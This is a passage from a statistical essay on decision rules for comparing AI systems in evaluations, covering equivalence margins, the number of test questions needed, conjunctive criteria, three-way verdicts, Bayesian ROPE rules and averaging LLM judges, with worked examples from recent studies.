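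Small samples need a larger multiplier than 1.645, such as 1.83 for ten questions. *Equivalence Tests* gives the formulas for two separate groups. When two AI systems answer the same questions, the standard error of the paired differences replaces the one in those formulas.

### How many items the test needs

A researcher can calculate how many questions an evaluation needs before running it. On a benchmark where every answer is right or wrong, the difference between two models on one question is +1, 0 or −1. Let p be the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models are equally accurate overall, the average difference is zero. The squared difference is 1 on a share p of the questions and 0 on the rest, so the variance is p. The standard error of the average difference over n questions is therefore √(p ÷ n).

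To pass the upper test, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. If the true difference is zero, the observed difference will be less than 0.842 standard errors above zero 80% of the time. The test therefore has an 80% chance of passing if the margin is 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors away from zero:

m = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(p ÷ n)

Solving for n gives the planning formula:

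n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p ÷ m)²

Singh applies it to two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, tested on 1,000 maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. One version was compressed with a method called GPTQ and the other with one called AWQ. Both methods are tuned on a sample of text, so Singh repeated the comparison with five samples and averaged the results. The GPTQ version scored 74.28% and the AWQ version 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. On 9.12% of the problems, only the GPTQ version was correct, and on 8.54%, only the AWQ version was. The two versions therefore disagreed on 17.66% of the problems, but nearly all of that disagreement cancelled out in the scores.

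With p = 0.1766 and m = 0.02, the formula gives 2,730 problems, almost three times the number Singh ran. For a single pair of runs on 1,000 problems, the 90% interval would extend 2.19 points on either side of the estimate, more than the margin, so the test could not have passed even if the two scores had been identical. Averaging over five samples of text narrows the interval somewhat. Singh records no equivalence verdict for this comparison, and having too few problems does not show that the versions differ.

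The true requirement is higher still. Singh describes the formula as giving 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when it holds. But 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing each test separately. If the true difference is zero, the estimate is too high to pass the upper test 20% of the time and too low to pass the lower test another 20%, so it passes both only 60% of the time. An 80% chance of passing both requires a 90% chance of passing each, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the requirement to 3,781 problems.

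The formula also assumes that the true difference is zero. If it is not, m has to be replaced by the distance from the true difference to the nearer margin, which is m minus the size of the true difference. The table shows the result for the same disagreement rate and a margin of 2 points.

| True difference (points) | Distance to the margin (points) | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2,730 |
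| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4,850 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 43,700 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1,092,000 |

Only the first row needs the correction for passing both tests, because in the others the estimate is very unlikely to reach the further margin. A researcher who expects compression to lower the score by a point should plan for about 10,900 problems. The standard GSM8K test set has only 1,319. At this disagreement rate, the smallest margin that one run of each model on the whole set could support is about 3.4 points, assuming no true difference between the models.

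Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam questions, Singh calculates 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. The number also depends on how often the compressed model and its original disagree, so a harder benchmark does not necessarily need more questions. GPQA's graduate-level science questions are harder than MMLU's, but compressed models typically disagree with their originals on only 4.8% of them, compared with 14.0% for MMLU. A margin of 2 points on GPQA therefore needs 749 questions.

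For scores from an LLM judge, the variance of the per-question differences replaces p. That variance was 0.84 in the ten-question example at the start, so a margin of half a point would require 21 questions, or 29 for an 80% chance of passing both tests. Singh describes this extension but does not test it.

### How often published claims state a margin

Singh also checked whether developers who claim equivalence say what they mean by it. The preregistered audit covered 17 claims about compressed models from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Singh excluded one because its supposed quotation did not appear in the source. None of the remaining 16 had a margin stated in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that was itself a result, such as the percentage of the original's score the compressed model kept. No result could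 have contradicted these claims, because the developers had not said how large a loss would be too large.

Singh therefore had to supply a margin. After withdrawing an earlier reading of the margin clause in the audit's registration, Singh used the 2 points named there. Five of the 16 sources reported too little to assess. Ten of the other 11 had tested enough questions according to the planning formula. The remaining one, the original GPTQ paper, tested 1,838 questions, but the formula required 2,010.

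Singh treats that shortfall as unsettled because none of the sources reports how often the two models disagreed. Singh estimated the rate from similar models in the public records, and for the middle half of those records, the number of questions required ranges from 1,364 to 4,328. With the stricter multiplier of 1.282, even the lowest requirement rises to about 1,890, so the GPTQ paper falls short across the whole range, while the other ten still have enough questions.

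So most of these developers had run large enough tests and could have stated a margin without further testing. Outsiders cannot check whether their models would have passed, because that requires each model's answers question by question, and none of the 16 sources released them for the tasks behind its claim. The audit is small and its claims are not a random sample, so it cannot show how common it is across the field to omit a margin.

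Commercial testing seems to have a similar gap. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, specialist firms test companies' AI products for up to three months, and according to the OECD, each engagement ends with a published case study or report. The programme asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. A developer who read all 29 case studies from 2025 and 2026 reports on the funding site Manifund that readers can work out the pass rule from only three of them, and that only one states a numeric threshold.

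The developer benefits from a low count because it is raising money for a tool that timestamps thresholds before a test, but it has published its classification of every case study for others to check. Testers may also have had a rule that their case study left out. One assurance firm told the developer that the firm's own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. Still, when a case study omits the rule, readers cannot tell which results would have counted as a failure.

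### Requiring every criterion to pass

A conjunctive rule, such as Cochran's, requires every part of a hypothesis to pass. The two one-sided tests form a rule of this kind, which is why an 80% chance of passing each became a 60% chance of passing both.

Sion used a conjunctive rule to exclude rival explanations. In the maze study, Sion trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to identify a place on the path that Gemma had rejected. The probe had to choose among six places and be right for both mazes in a pair. But a program might also find the place from clues in the text, so Sion registered four simpler predictors to compare with the probe. The hypothesis would count as "met" only if the 95% interval for the probe's lead over each of the four was entirely above zero.

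| Opponent | Its accuracy | Probe's lead (points) | 95% interval | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the prompt's word representations | 0.0% | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.8 | Yes |
| Same kind of probe, trained on scrambled answers | 2.0% | 0.0 | −2.1 to 2.0 | No |
| Features of the text plus Gemma's choice | 19.5% | −17.4 | −22.0 to −12.9 | No |
| Elimination, after guessing the other places | about 2.0% | 0.1 | −1.6 to 2.0 | No |

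The verdict was "not met". The probe was right on 2.0% of pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. It still passed the first test, because the baseline in that test got no pairs right. If Sion had registered only that baseline, a probe no better than chance would have counted as a success. The failure is weak evidence about Gemma, because in later exploratory checks the same kind of probe could not reliably identify even places printed in the prompt.

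Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, registered a much longer list. The study had two OpenAI models turn short accounts of psychological theories into sets of equations. Some accounts were in ordinary prose, and others presented the same statements as labelled instructions about what to hold fixed, what to change and which way the result should move. Panossian predicted that the labelled format would make the two models' equations behave more alike, with one hypothesis for changes to a single input and another for changes to two inputs at once.

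Each of the two hypotheses had 27 criteria, and each criterion had to pass on both the raw responses and their ranks, for a total of 108 checks. Supporting both hypotheses required passing every check. Only 19 passed, so neither hypothesis was supported. For the main measures, the criteria required a p-value of at most 0.05 and an effect of at least 0.15, which guards against both chance results and trivial effects.

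The labelled format had one effect that looked substantial. When two inputs changed at once, it reduced the distance between the models' equations by 0.517 on the raw scale (p = 0.001), but by only 0.069 on the rank scale (p = 0.03), which missed the minimum of 0.15. These figures are relative to the average distance, so 0.15 corresponds to a cut of about 14%. Panossian noticed after seeing the results that ranking compresses such gaps, so the same minimum may be harder to reach on the rank scale. A researcher who registers two scales should therefore work out a threshold for each. The verdict did not depend on this, because the rule also required a score of 0.80 for matching equations from the same account, and the scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected by chance.

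A real effect can easily fail at least one criterion on a long list. The figures in the table apply if the criteria are independent and each has a 5% chance of passing when there is no effect.

| Criteria that must all pass | False support if there is no effect | Support for a real effect, 80% chance on each | Support for a real effect, 95% chance on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 95% |
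| 2 | 0.25% | 64% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 41% | 81% |
| 27 | Practically zero | 0.2% | 25% |

For an 80% chance of passing all 27, each criterion would need a 99.2% chance. Real criteria are seldom independent. Several of Panossian's criteria test the same quantity in different ways, and criteria that always pass or fail together have the same error rates as a single one. The protection against false support can also be weaker than the table suggests. If three of four effects are real and large but the fourth does not exist, false support depends only on the fourth test, which passes by chance 5% of the time.

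Researchers therefore have to estimate the actual chance for a given list by simulation. Before registering, they can generate many artificial datasets containing the smallest effect of interest, apply the whole rule to each and count how often it returns support. Panossian included no test with a known effect, so it is unclear how often a real effect would have passed all 108 checks.

A researcher can also require only some of the criteria to pass. With four independent criteria and an 80% chance of passing each, requiring any three instead of all four raises the chance of support for a real effect from 41% to 82%, while the chance of false support when there is no effect is only 0.05%. This works well when the criteria are repeated measurements of the same thing. It would not have suited Sion's study, because a probe could then have passed despite doing worse than the predictor that used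 only the text and Gemma's choice.

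## Rules that turn a result into one of three verdicts

A single threshold divides results into passes and failures. Many decision rules add a middle verdict for results that are neither clear passes nor clear failures. The meaning of this verdict depends on what the rule compares with the threshold.

A point rule compares only the estimate with the threshold, so "weakly supported" in Cochran's study meant that the wiki's lead was in the right direction but too small, however precisely the study measured it. An interval rule compares the whole confidence interval with the threshold. Its middle verdict, usually "inconclusive", means that the interval contains both values that would count as success and values that would not.

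More data should eventually turn an inconclusive verdict into a firm one, but if the wiki's true lead is one point, a larger study will only make the "weakly supported" verdict more certain.

### Unsupported, refuted, inconclusive and invalid

Suppose a researcher predicts that system A will lead system B by at least 2 points. If the interval for the lead runs from −1 to 1, the data exclude the predicted lead and refute the prediction. If it runs from −1 to 5, the result is inconclusive. The prediction is unsupported in both cases, but "unsupported" is a poor verdict on its own because readers tend to take it as "refuted".

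Some rules can refute a claim but not establish it. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, built a language model that plays the human user when researchers test companion chatbots. To test whether people could tell the model from a real user, they showed raters two possible next messages, one from each, and asked which was real. The raters chose the model's message in 37.8% of 360 judgements, with an interval from 31.9% to 43.5%. Since the interval lies below 50%, the team does not claim that the model is indistinguishable from a person. A result near 50% would not have established the claim either, because careless raters would also produce one.

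A result is invalid if the study did not measure what the hypothesis is about. Cochran's unregistered analysis of citations initially had this problem. GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited passages supported each claim in an answer, but the script kept only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. This shortened the evidence for 128 of retrieval's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki's 241. With the shortened passages, 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims were judged supported, against 18.9% of retrieval's. With full passages, the figures were 41.5% for the wiki and 53.8% for retrieval.

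Cochran had also set a rule in advance for when to trust the scorer. The scorer had to agree with human annotators on at least 70% of a sample of claims and score at least 0.40 on a measure that discounts chance agreement. Even after the correction, it agreed with one annotator on 69 of 100 claims and with the other on 65. Calling the original result "inconclusive" would have suggested scoring more claims, but doing so with the faulty script would only have made the wrong result more precise.

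Researchers need to register the grounds for "invalid" in advance, just as Sion registered a minimum number of mazes.

### Equivalent, different or inconclusive

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared systems that sort social media posts into joy, sadness, anger and fear. Some were general language models. Others were decision models, which return a probability for each answer on a fixed list. The team also fine-tuned smaller models, called encoders, on labelled posts from each dataset. Quality is a score from 0 to 100 that gives the four emotions equal weight, averaged over up to ten datasets, and the equivalence margin is 2 points. For each pair of systems, the rule has three steps:

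1. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 2 points of zero on both sides, the systems are equivalent.
2. If not, and the difference is statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, they are different.
3. If neither condition holds, the comparison is inconclusive.

The first step is the pair of one-sided tests described under "Setting the threshold". The study produced all three outcomes.

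| Comparison | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions minus GPT-6 Luna, the language model it runs on | +0.1 | −0.5 to 0.7 | Equivalent |
| Jev, a decision model, minus a fine-tuned encoder | −0.9 | −4.0 to 0.7 | Inconclusive |
| Strands Decider 2B, a small decision model, minus the same encoder | −4.8 | −7.5 to −3.6 | Different |

An ordinary test would have found no significant difference in either of the first two comparisons, although the second is consistent with a gap of 4 points. Piccolo and colleagues did not preregister the study. They wrote the plan after seeing each system's average score but before testing any comparison, so they could in principle have chosen the margin to suit the scores.

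Liu and colleagues use a similar rule with a stricter condition for a difference:

1. If the difference is statistically significant and the estimate is larger than the margin, the two versions are separable.
2. If the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin, they are equivalent.
3. If neither condition holds, the comparison is undetermined.

The main measure is how much more often a simulated user talks about feelings to a considerate chatbot than to one that lectures. It runs from −1 to 1, and the margin is 0.20. Models trained on synthetic conversations scored 0.61, and those trained only on real conversations scored 0.08. This difference is large and certain enough to count as separable.

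The team later added a margin of 0.15 as a check, and reported "undetermined" wherever the two margins gave different verdicts. One comparison tested whether a large model still learned when to make disclosures if its training examples omitted the conditions for each one. The difference was −0.047, and the verdict was "equivalent" even at 0.15. The published interval runs from −0.170 to 0.070, past the stricter margin, so it is presumably the 95% interval. The lower end of the matching 90% interval would be about −0.15, almost exactly at the margin.

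### Replicated, direction holds or not replicated

A replication's rule usually concerns whether an earlier effect has appeared again. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, studied how language models use a limited number of noisy measurements when searching for the best of 160,000 simulated candidates. They registered six comparisons between prompts, and one was significant after correction. DeepSeek V3.1 picked better final candidates when the prompt included a rule for choosing the winner, with a gain of 0.070 on a scale where the best candidate is worth 8.762.

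Karim and Keon then repeated that comparison on 120 new random seeds under a rule they had fixed in advance:

1. If the average gain is positive and its 95% interval excludes zero, the finding replicates.
2. If the average gain is positive but the interval includes zero, the "direction holds", without significance.
3. If the average gain is zero or negative, the finding does not replicate.

The average gain was 0.008, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.052. One run with an unreadable answer was excluded. Of the remaining 119 pairs, 37 improved, 33 got worse and 49 did not change. The verdict is therefore "direction holds".

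The label is too favorable to the original finding. The interval ends below 0.070 and also below 0.06, the smallest effect the study was designed to detect. With an equivalence margin of 0.06, the same result would show that the two prompts are equivalent. Karim and Keon write elsewhere in the paper that the finding "did not hold up", which describes the evidence better than their verdict does. In an unregistered check, they found that the average with the rule was 7.736 both times, while the average without it rose from 7.664 to 7.728. The original gain probably came mostly from an unusually low average in the control group.

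The rule gave the wrong verdict because it tested only the sign of the gain and whether the gain differed from zero. It would have given the right verdict if it had also counted the finding as failing to replicate when the interval excludes the smallest effect of interest.

A middle verdict can also cover results between two thresholds. Karim and Keon ran a separate test of whether models repeat measurements they know to be exact, which wastes the budget. They would consider the habit confirmed if the repeat share was 25% or more, attribute it to the simulation if the share was 5% or less, and call anything in between "partial". Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 repeated 45.0% and 55.8% of their measurements. Opus 4.7 repeated 24.2%, or 29 out of 120, and one more repeat would have changed its verdict from "partial" to "confirmed".

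### The Bayesian rule

Kruschke (2018), in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values*, explains a three-way rule based on the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible difference after the data are in. Kruschke had introduced the approach in 2011, in *Bayesian Assessment of Null Values Via Parameter Estimation and Model Comparison*. The researcher first sets a region of practical equivalence, or ROPE, containing the differences too small to matter. It does the same job as an equivalence margin. The researcher then finds the 95% highest density interval, the shortest range that holds 95% of the probability, and compares the two:

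1. If the whole interval lies outside the region, the researcher rejects the idea that there is no difference.
2. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the researcher accepts that idea for practical purposes.
3. If the interval crosses an edge of the region, the researcher leaves the question undecided.

Rejection takes more here than under the rules above, because the interval has to clear the whole region and not just zero.

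The verdict can depend on the width of the region. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on stopping language model evaluations early, applied the rule to nine sets of results at six widths. One set counted as equivalent at ±0.005, three at ±0.01, five at ±0.02 and eight at ±0.05. The ninth did so only at ±0.20. No set showed a difference at any width.

The verdict can also depend on when the researcher stops collecting data. In an example from *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026), a researcher who stopped at step 126 would reject, one who stopped at 598 would be undecided, and one who stopped at 804 would accept. A registration of this rule therefore has to fix both the region and the stopping point.

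*The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* objects that the verdict can depend on which scale the researcher uses, because the shortest interval on one scale is not generally the shortest on another. Suppose the measure is A's error rate divided by B's, the region runs from 0.80 to 1.25, and the logarithm of the ratio has a bell-shaped posterior with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.095. On the ratio scale, the shortest 95% interval runs from 0.856 to 1.244, which is inside the region, so the researcher accepts equivalence. For the same systems and data, the shortest 95% interval on the logarithmic scale converts back to 0.864 to 1.254, which extends past the region's upper edge, so the researcher is undecided.

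An interval that cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end avoids the problem, because its ends convert exactly from one scale to the other. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) proposes the more direct solution of reporting the probability that the difference lies inside the region and deciding when that probability exceeds 95%. In the example, that probability is 97% on either scale.

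### One data set under five rules

In an invented example, A and B answer the same 3,000 questions. Only A is right on 138 of them and only B is right on 102, so A leads by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.52 points. The 90% interval runs from 0.35 to 2.05, the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 2.21, and the p-value is 0.02.

In this example, the threshold, the margin and the edge of the Bayesian region are all 2 points, and an earlier study found A ahead. With a prior that favours no value, the highest density interval matches the 95% confidence interval. The table also gives the verdicts for smaller and larger tests with the same proportions of right and wrong answers.

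| Rule | 1,000 questions | 3,000 questions | 4,000 questions | 16,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran's point rule | Weakly supported | Weakly supported | Weakly supported | Weakly supported |
| Piccolo and colleagues | Inconclusive | Different | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Liu and colleagues | Undetermined | Undetermined | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Karim and Keon | Direction holds | Replicated | Replicated | Replicated |
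| Kruschke | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Equivalent |

With 3,000 questions, the five rules give five different labels, of which only "undetermined" and "undecided" mean the same thing. The point rule gives the same verdict throughout because it doesn't use the number of questions.

The second row looks contradictory because adding a thousand questions changes the verdict from "different" to "equivalent", although the lead is still 1.2 points and is even more clearly distinguishable from zero. With 3,000 questions, the interval narrowly crosses the margin, so the rule goes on to the test for a difference. With 4,000, the interval runs from 0.46 to 1.94, which is inside the margin, so the rule stops at the first step without testing for a difference.

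With 16,000 questions, a researcher could announce that A's lead has replicated or that A and B are equivalent. Both statements would be correct, because A is better, but by less than the margin. A reader who sees only one of them would be misled.

### Gaps, overlaps and unreachable verdicts

Before registering a rule, a researcher can try it on awkward results, such as a difference of zero, an estimate exactly on the threshold, or a difference that is statistically significant but small. The rule should give exactly one verdict for each.

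The result with 4,000 questions meets two of Piccolo and colleagues' conditions, because the difference is significant and the interval lies inside the margin. Singh's records of compressed models imply 11 such results. Piccolo and colleagues avoid the conflict by testing for equivalence first. If a registration listed the same two conditions without an order, the researcher could choose the verdict after seeing the result. Liu and colleagues' conditions cannot conflict, because an interval inside the margin cannot contain an estimate larger than the margin. A researcher could also add a fourth verdict, such as "different, but by less than the margin", which would give readers more information.

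Gaps are harder to notice than overlaps because they often involve results that nobody expects.

| Rule | Result with no verdict | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, first hypothesis | One lead is exactly zero and the other is not negative | Refuted if either lead is zero or negative |
| Piccolo and colleagues, matching a fine-tuned encoder | The untrained system is significantly better | Add a verdict for "better" |
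| Piccolo and colleagues, stability under different prompts | The average variation is exactly 2 points | Rejected if it is 2 points or more |

The registered rule, as Cochran's paper paraphrases it, doesn't cover an average of exactly zero, though the registration may. If the registration doesn't either, the gap would matter, because that result is quite likely in this study.

Sometimes a rule can't be applied because the score it uses is undefined. For a simulation, Karim and Keon registered a score that measured where each result fell between the results of two fixed strategies. In four settings, the strategy meant to do better did no better than the other, so the score was undefined and they based no claim on it.

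A study may be too small to reach one of its verdicts, as in Singh's example with 1,000 maths problems. In Piccolo and colleagues' comparisons with fine-tuned encoders, the 90% intervals were 4.5 to 5.8 points wide, too wide to fit between −2 and +2 points. The team acknowledges this and estimates that, even if the systems were truly equal, it would have needed test sets four to seven times larger for an 80% chance of an interval that fit. Karim and Keon had the same problem when they checked their prompts, because 60 pairs of runs were too few to meet their registered margin of 0.06 in four of six comparisons.

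Finally, a rule may require much weaker evidence for one verdict than for its opposite. Piccolo and colleagues call a system stable only if the whole 90% interval for its variation across prompts lies below 2 points, but they reject stability whenever the estimate exceeds 2. Strands Decider 2B had an estimated variation of 1.2 points with an upper limit of 2.04, so its verdict was "inconclusive". The same rule would have rejected stability for a system with an estimate of 2.1 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.7, although that interval also includes values on both sides of 2 and so leaves the question just as unresolved.

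### How often the middle verdict misleads

Whether a verdict of "weakly supported" is mild evidence for a hypothesis depends on how often the rule gives that verdict when there is no effect. That rate can be estimated for Cochran's rule. Suppose the wiki's lead on connection is certain to pass, so the verdict depends only on organisation. The primary judge's four differences have a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives a standard error of 0.71.

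The average moves in steps of 0.25, so the chance that it is exactly zero is approximately the area under a normal curve between −0.125 and 0.125. Those limits are 0.18 standard errors from zero, which makes the area 14%. The remaining 86% is split equally between positive and negative averages. The same method gives the chance of each verdict for other true leads.

| True lead on organisation | Supported | Weakly supported | No verdict (exactly zero) | Refuted |
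|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 57% | 43% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

These figures are calculated with a normal approximation and do not come from Cochran's paper. They are inexact because there are only four scores and the standard error is itself an estimate, but the pattern is clear. The hypothesis has a 43% chance of being "weakly supported" if the two systems are equally well organised, and the same chance if the true lead is exactly the 2 points Cochran predicted. The verdict therefore doesn't help decide between no lead and the predicted one, and is evidence only for a lead somewhere in between.

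Averaging the two judges' scores makes little difference. The steps shrink to 0.125 and the standard error to 0.66. As a result, if there is no true lead, the chance of exactly zero falls to about 8% and the chance of "weakly supported" rises to about 46%.

The replication rule has a similar weakness. If the prompt has no effect, the average gain will be positive in 50% of studies and significantly positive in 2.5%, so the verdict will be "direction holds" in 47.5%. If the true gain is the original 0.070, the standard error implied by Karim and Keon's interval, 0.022, gives an 88% chance of "replicated" and a 12% chance of "direction holds". Despite its encouraging name, "direction holds" is therefore evidence against the original finding, because it is about four times as likely if the prompt has no effect as if the original effect is real.

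"Inconclusive" is a safer verdict because it doesn't commit the researcher to a direction, but it is also easy to obtain. In the 1,000-question version of the invented test, Piccolo and colleagues' rule would return it about half the time if A and B were equally good. A researcher who wants to avoid finding that two systems are equivalent can keep the test small, so the verdict should be reported with a planned sample size.

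### Whether to sort results at all

Some statisticians think researchers should stop sorting results into categories. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane made the case in *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (2019), a comment in *Nature* that more than 800 researchers signed. In one of their examples, two studies both estimated that anti-inflammatory drugs raised the risk of irregular heartbeat by 20%. The interval ran from 9% to 33% in the earlier study, and from a 3% decrease to a 48% increase in the later one. The later team reported no association and said its results contrasted with the earlier ones, although the estimates were the same. Amrhein and colleagues expect similar mistakes from any method that sorts results into categories, including Bayesian methods.

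McShane, Gal, Gelman and colleagues, in *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019), want researchers to treat the p-value as a continuous measure and weigh it alongside prior evidence, the mechanism's plausibility, data quality, and costs and benefits. Greenland and colleagues, quoted in *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019), call estimating effects and their uncertainty "far more important for scientific inference and sound judgment than any such classification". Even supporters of Kruschke's rule accept part of this criticism. *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, a companion to Kruschke's textbook, says that a decision to accept or reject reduces everything known about an effect to "a single bit of information".

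Mayo replies, in *P-value Thresholds: Forfeit at Your Peril* (2019), that a researcher who cannot name in advance any result that would fail to support a claim has not tested the claim. Without thresholds, an advocate can describe almost any result as somewhat favourable. Lakens (2017) similarly defends categories, arguing in a blog post that a study should be able to conclude that an effect is absent as well as that it is present, and that an estimate alone does not establish either. With Uygun Tunç and Tunç, Lakens later argued that yes-or-no claims allow other researchers to contradict a finding, and that a procedure with known error rates limits how often such claims are wrong.

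The two sides are partly discussing different stages of a study. Mayo's argument is about what researchers commit to beforehand, and it is convincing when the developers of the AI systems being compared may want a particular answer. The critics' main examples are about what readers conclude afterwards, and the "direction holds" verdict on a gain of 0.008 shows that adding a third category does not solve that problem. Neither argument justifies withholding the estimate and its interval once the rule has produced a verdict.

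Piccolo and colleagues also report the smallest margin at which each pair of systems would have counted as equivalent. The official verdict on Jev and the fine-tuned encoder is "inconclusive", but that margin is about 4 points. A company that could tolerate a loss of 5 points can therefore treat the two as interchangeable, while one that could tolerate only 3 needs a larger test.

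## Primary and adjusted readings of the same result

A decision rule can give different verdicts on the same data, depending on how researchers calculate the result. In Cochran's wiki study, averaging two judges' scores lowered the wiki's lead on organisation from 2.000 to 1.625, which changed the verdict from "supported" to "weakly supported". Researchers also make other kinds of adjustment, each to correct a different problem.

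| Adjustment | What it corrects | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging several judges | One judge's peculiarities | Errors the judges share |
| Correcting for judge error | A measured gap between the judge and human graders | Errors in the human grades |
| Controlling for answer length | A preference for longer answers | Other preferences about style |
| Correcting for many tests | Chance findings among several tests | Bias in the measurements |
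| Changing the scoring definition | A definition that counts the wrong answers | Mistakes in applying the new definition |

An adjustment can replace the primary reading or accompany it. Cochran's averaging replaced it because the registered rule applied to the averages once the judges disagreed by enough. A sensitivity analysis, such as recalculating the lead with one question left out at a time, accompanies the primary reading without changing the verdict. Researchers have to specify each adjustment's role in the registration. Otherwise, a researcher who has seen both readings can call the more favorable one the result and the other a check.

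### Averaging several judges

When two judges make errors of the same typical size, averaging their scores halves the error variance if the errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of r, the variance falls only to (1 + r) ÷ 2 of its original value, which is 90% when r is 0.8. Averaging does not reduce a preference that both judges share to the same degree.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how far LLM judges differ from people and from each other. Han and Kim took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two anonymous models' answers to a request and vote for the better one. Five LLM judges from three companies chose between the same pairs of answers. Han and Kim then ranked the nine models by each judge's choices and by the human votes.

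The first hypothesis was that judges would often disagree with people about single answers but would still rank the systems much as people did. The registered rule required a median Cohen's kappa below 0.6, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It also required a median Kendall's tau above 0.8, where 1 means two rankings are identical. The median kappa of 0.217 met the first condition, but the median tau of 0.667 did not meet the second, so the hypothesis was not supported.

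| Judge | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs of systems in the opposite order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.778 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim registered a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing some of the results. The hypothesis could not have passed even with the sixth judge included, because given the other five scores, the median of six would have been at most 0.778.

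The majority vote did worse than the two best judges and better than the other three. Combining judges is therefore a reasonable hedge for a researcher who has no human votes to show which judge is best. A researcher with some human votes may do better by using them to pick a judge.

Han and Kim also hypothesized that a conclusion is more often right when judges from two companies both reach it. They tested this with the three cheapest judges on 23 pairs of systems where the human votes had a clear winner. Requiring two judges to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%, and the verdict was "supported". But the whole gain came from filtering out one poor judge, Luna, which reached a conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of 23 and made the same mistake on the remaining pair, so requiring them to agree gained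 nothing. Any check that involved Luna left a conclusion for only eight pairs.

The judges also tended to disagree with people on the same comparisons. When all three cheap judges picked a winner, all three contradicted the human vote 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were unrelated. Part of this overlap may come from odd votes, since each comparison had only one voter, as Han and Kim point out. Either way, a researcher who treats the three judges as independent will be overconfident.

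Averaging the two judges' leads can also strengthen a result. It lowered the leads on organisation and grounding but raised the lead on connection from 6.25 to 6.625, although Cochran describes the averaged reading as more conservative than the primary one. The average lies between the two judges' leads, so it is lower than the primary reading only when the second judge is less favourable to the hypothesis. If the primary judge had put the lead on organisation at 1.75 and the second judge had put it at 2.5, averaging would have changed the verdict from "weakly supported" to "supported".

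In the actual study, the second judge gave the wiki a smaller lead partly because the wiki's scores were already at the top of the scale. Cochran's tables imply that this judge gave the wiki 10 out of 10 for organisation on all four questions that combine papers, and gave the retrieval system 10, 10, 8 and 7. With those retrieval scores, the wiki's lead of 1.25 was the largest possible. The average of the two judges' leads could therefore have reached 2.0 only if the primary judge had put the lead at 2.75 or more.

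### A trigger that almost always fires

Cochran's rule required averaging if the judges' scores for any single answer differed by more than 2 points. The calculations below use the tables in Cochran's paper but do not appear in it.

The judges differed by more than 2 points on 4 of the 26 organisation scores. Cochran had planned for the second judge to score three questions, which gives six scores per criterion. If each score independently had a 4 in 26 chance of such a gap, the chance of at least one gap would be

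1 − (22 ÷ 26)⁶ = 63%

and over all 26 scores it would be 99%.

| Criterion | Gaps above 2 (of 26) | Chance of firing over 6 scores | Chance of firing over 26 scores | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 3 | 52% | 96% | 1.27 |
| Organisation | 4 | 63% | 99% | 1.35 |
| Conflict awareness | 5 | 72% | Over 99% | 2.04 |
| Grounding | 13 | 98% | Over 99% | 2.96 |

The percentages are rough because the gaps are not really independent (all four gaps on organisation concern the retrieval system's answers). But a trigger based on the largest gap becomes more likely to fire as the number of scores grows, however well the judges agree in general. With 26 scores, the rule came close to requiring averaging in every case.

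A trigger based on the average gap would not have this problem. If Cochran had registered averaging for any criterion with an average gap above 2 points, grounding would have qualified but organisation would not. The primary reading of 2.000 would then have decided the first hypothesis, changing the main verdict to "supported".

The trigger also responded to answers that were not part of the test. All three large gaps between the judges on connection were on single-fact questions, which the first hypothesis does not use. On the four questions it does use, the judges never differed by more than 2 points on connection. If only those four had counted, the lead on connection would have stayed at 6.25. Organisation would still have qualified because of a single 3-point gap.

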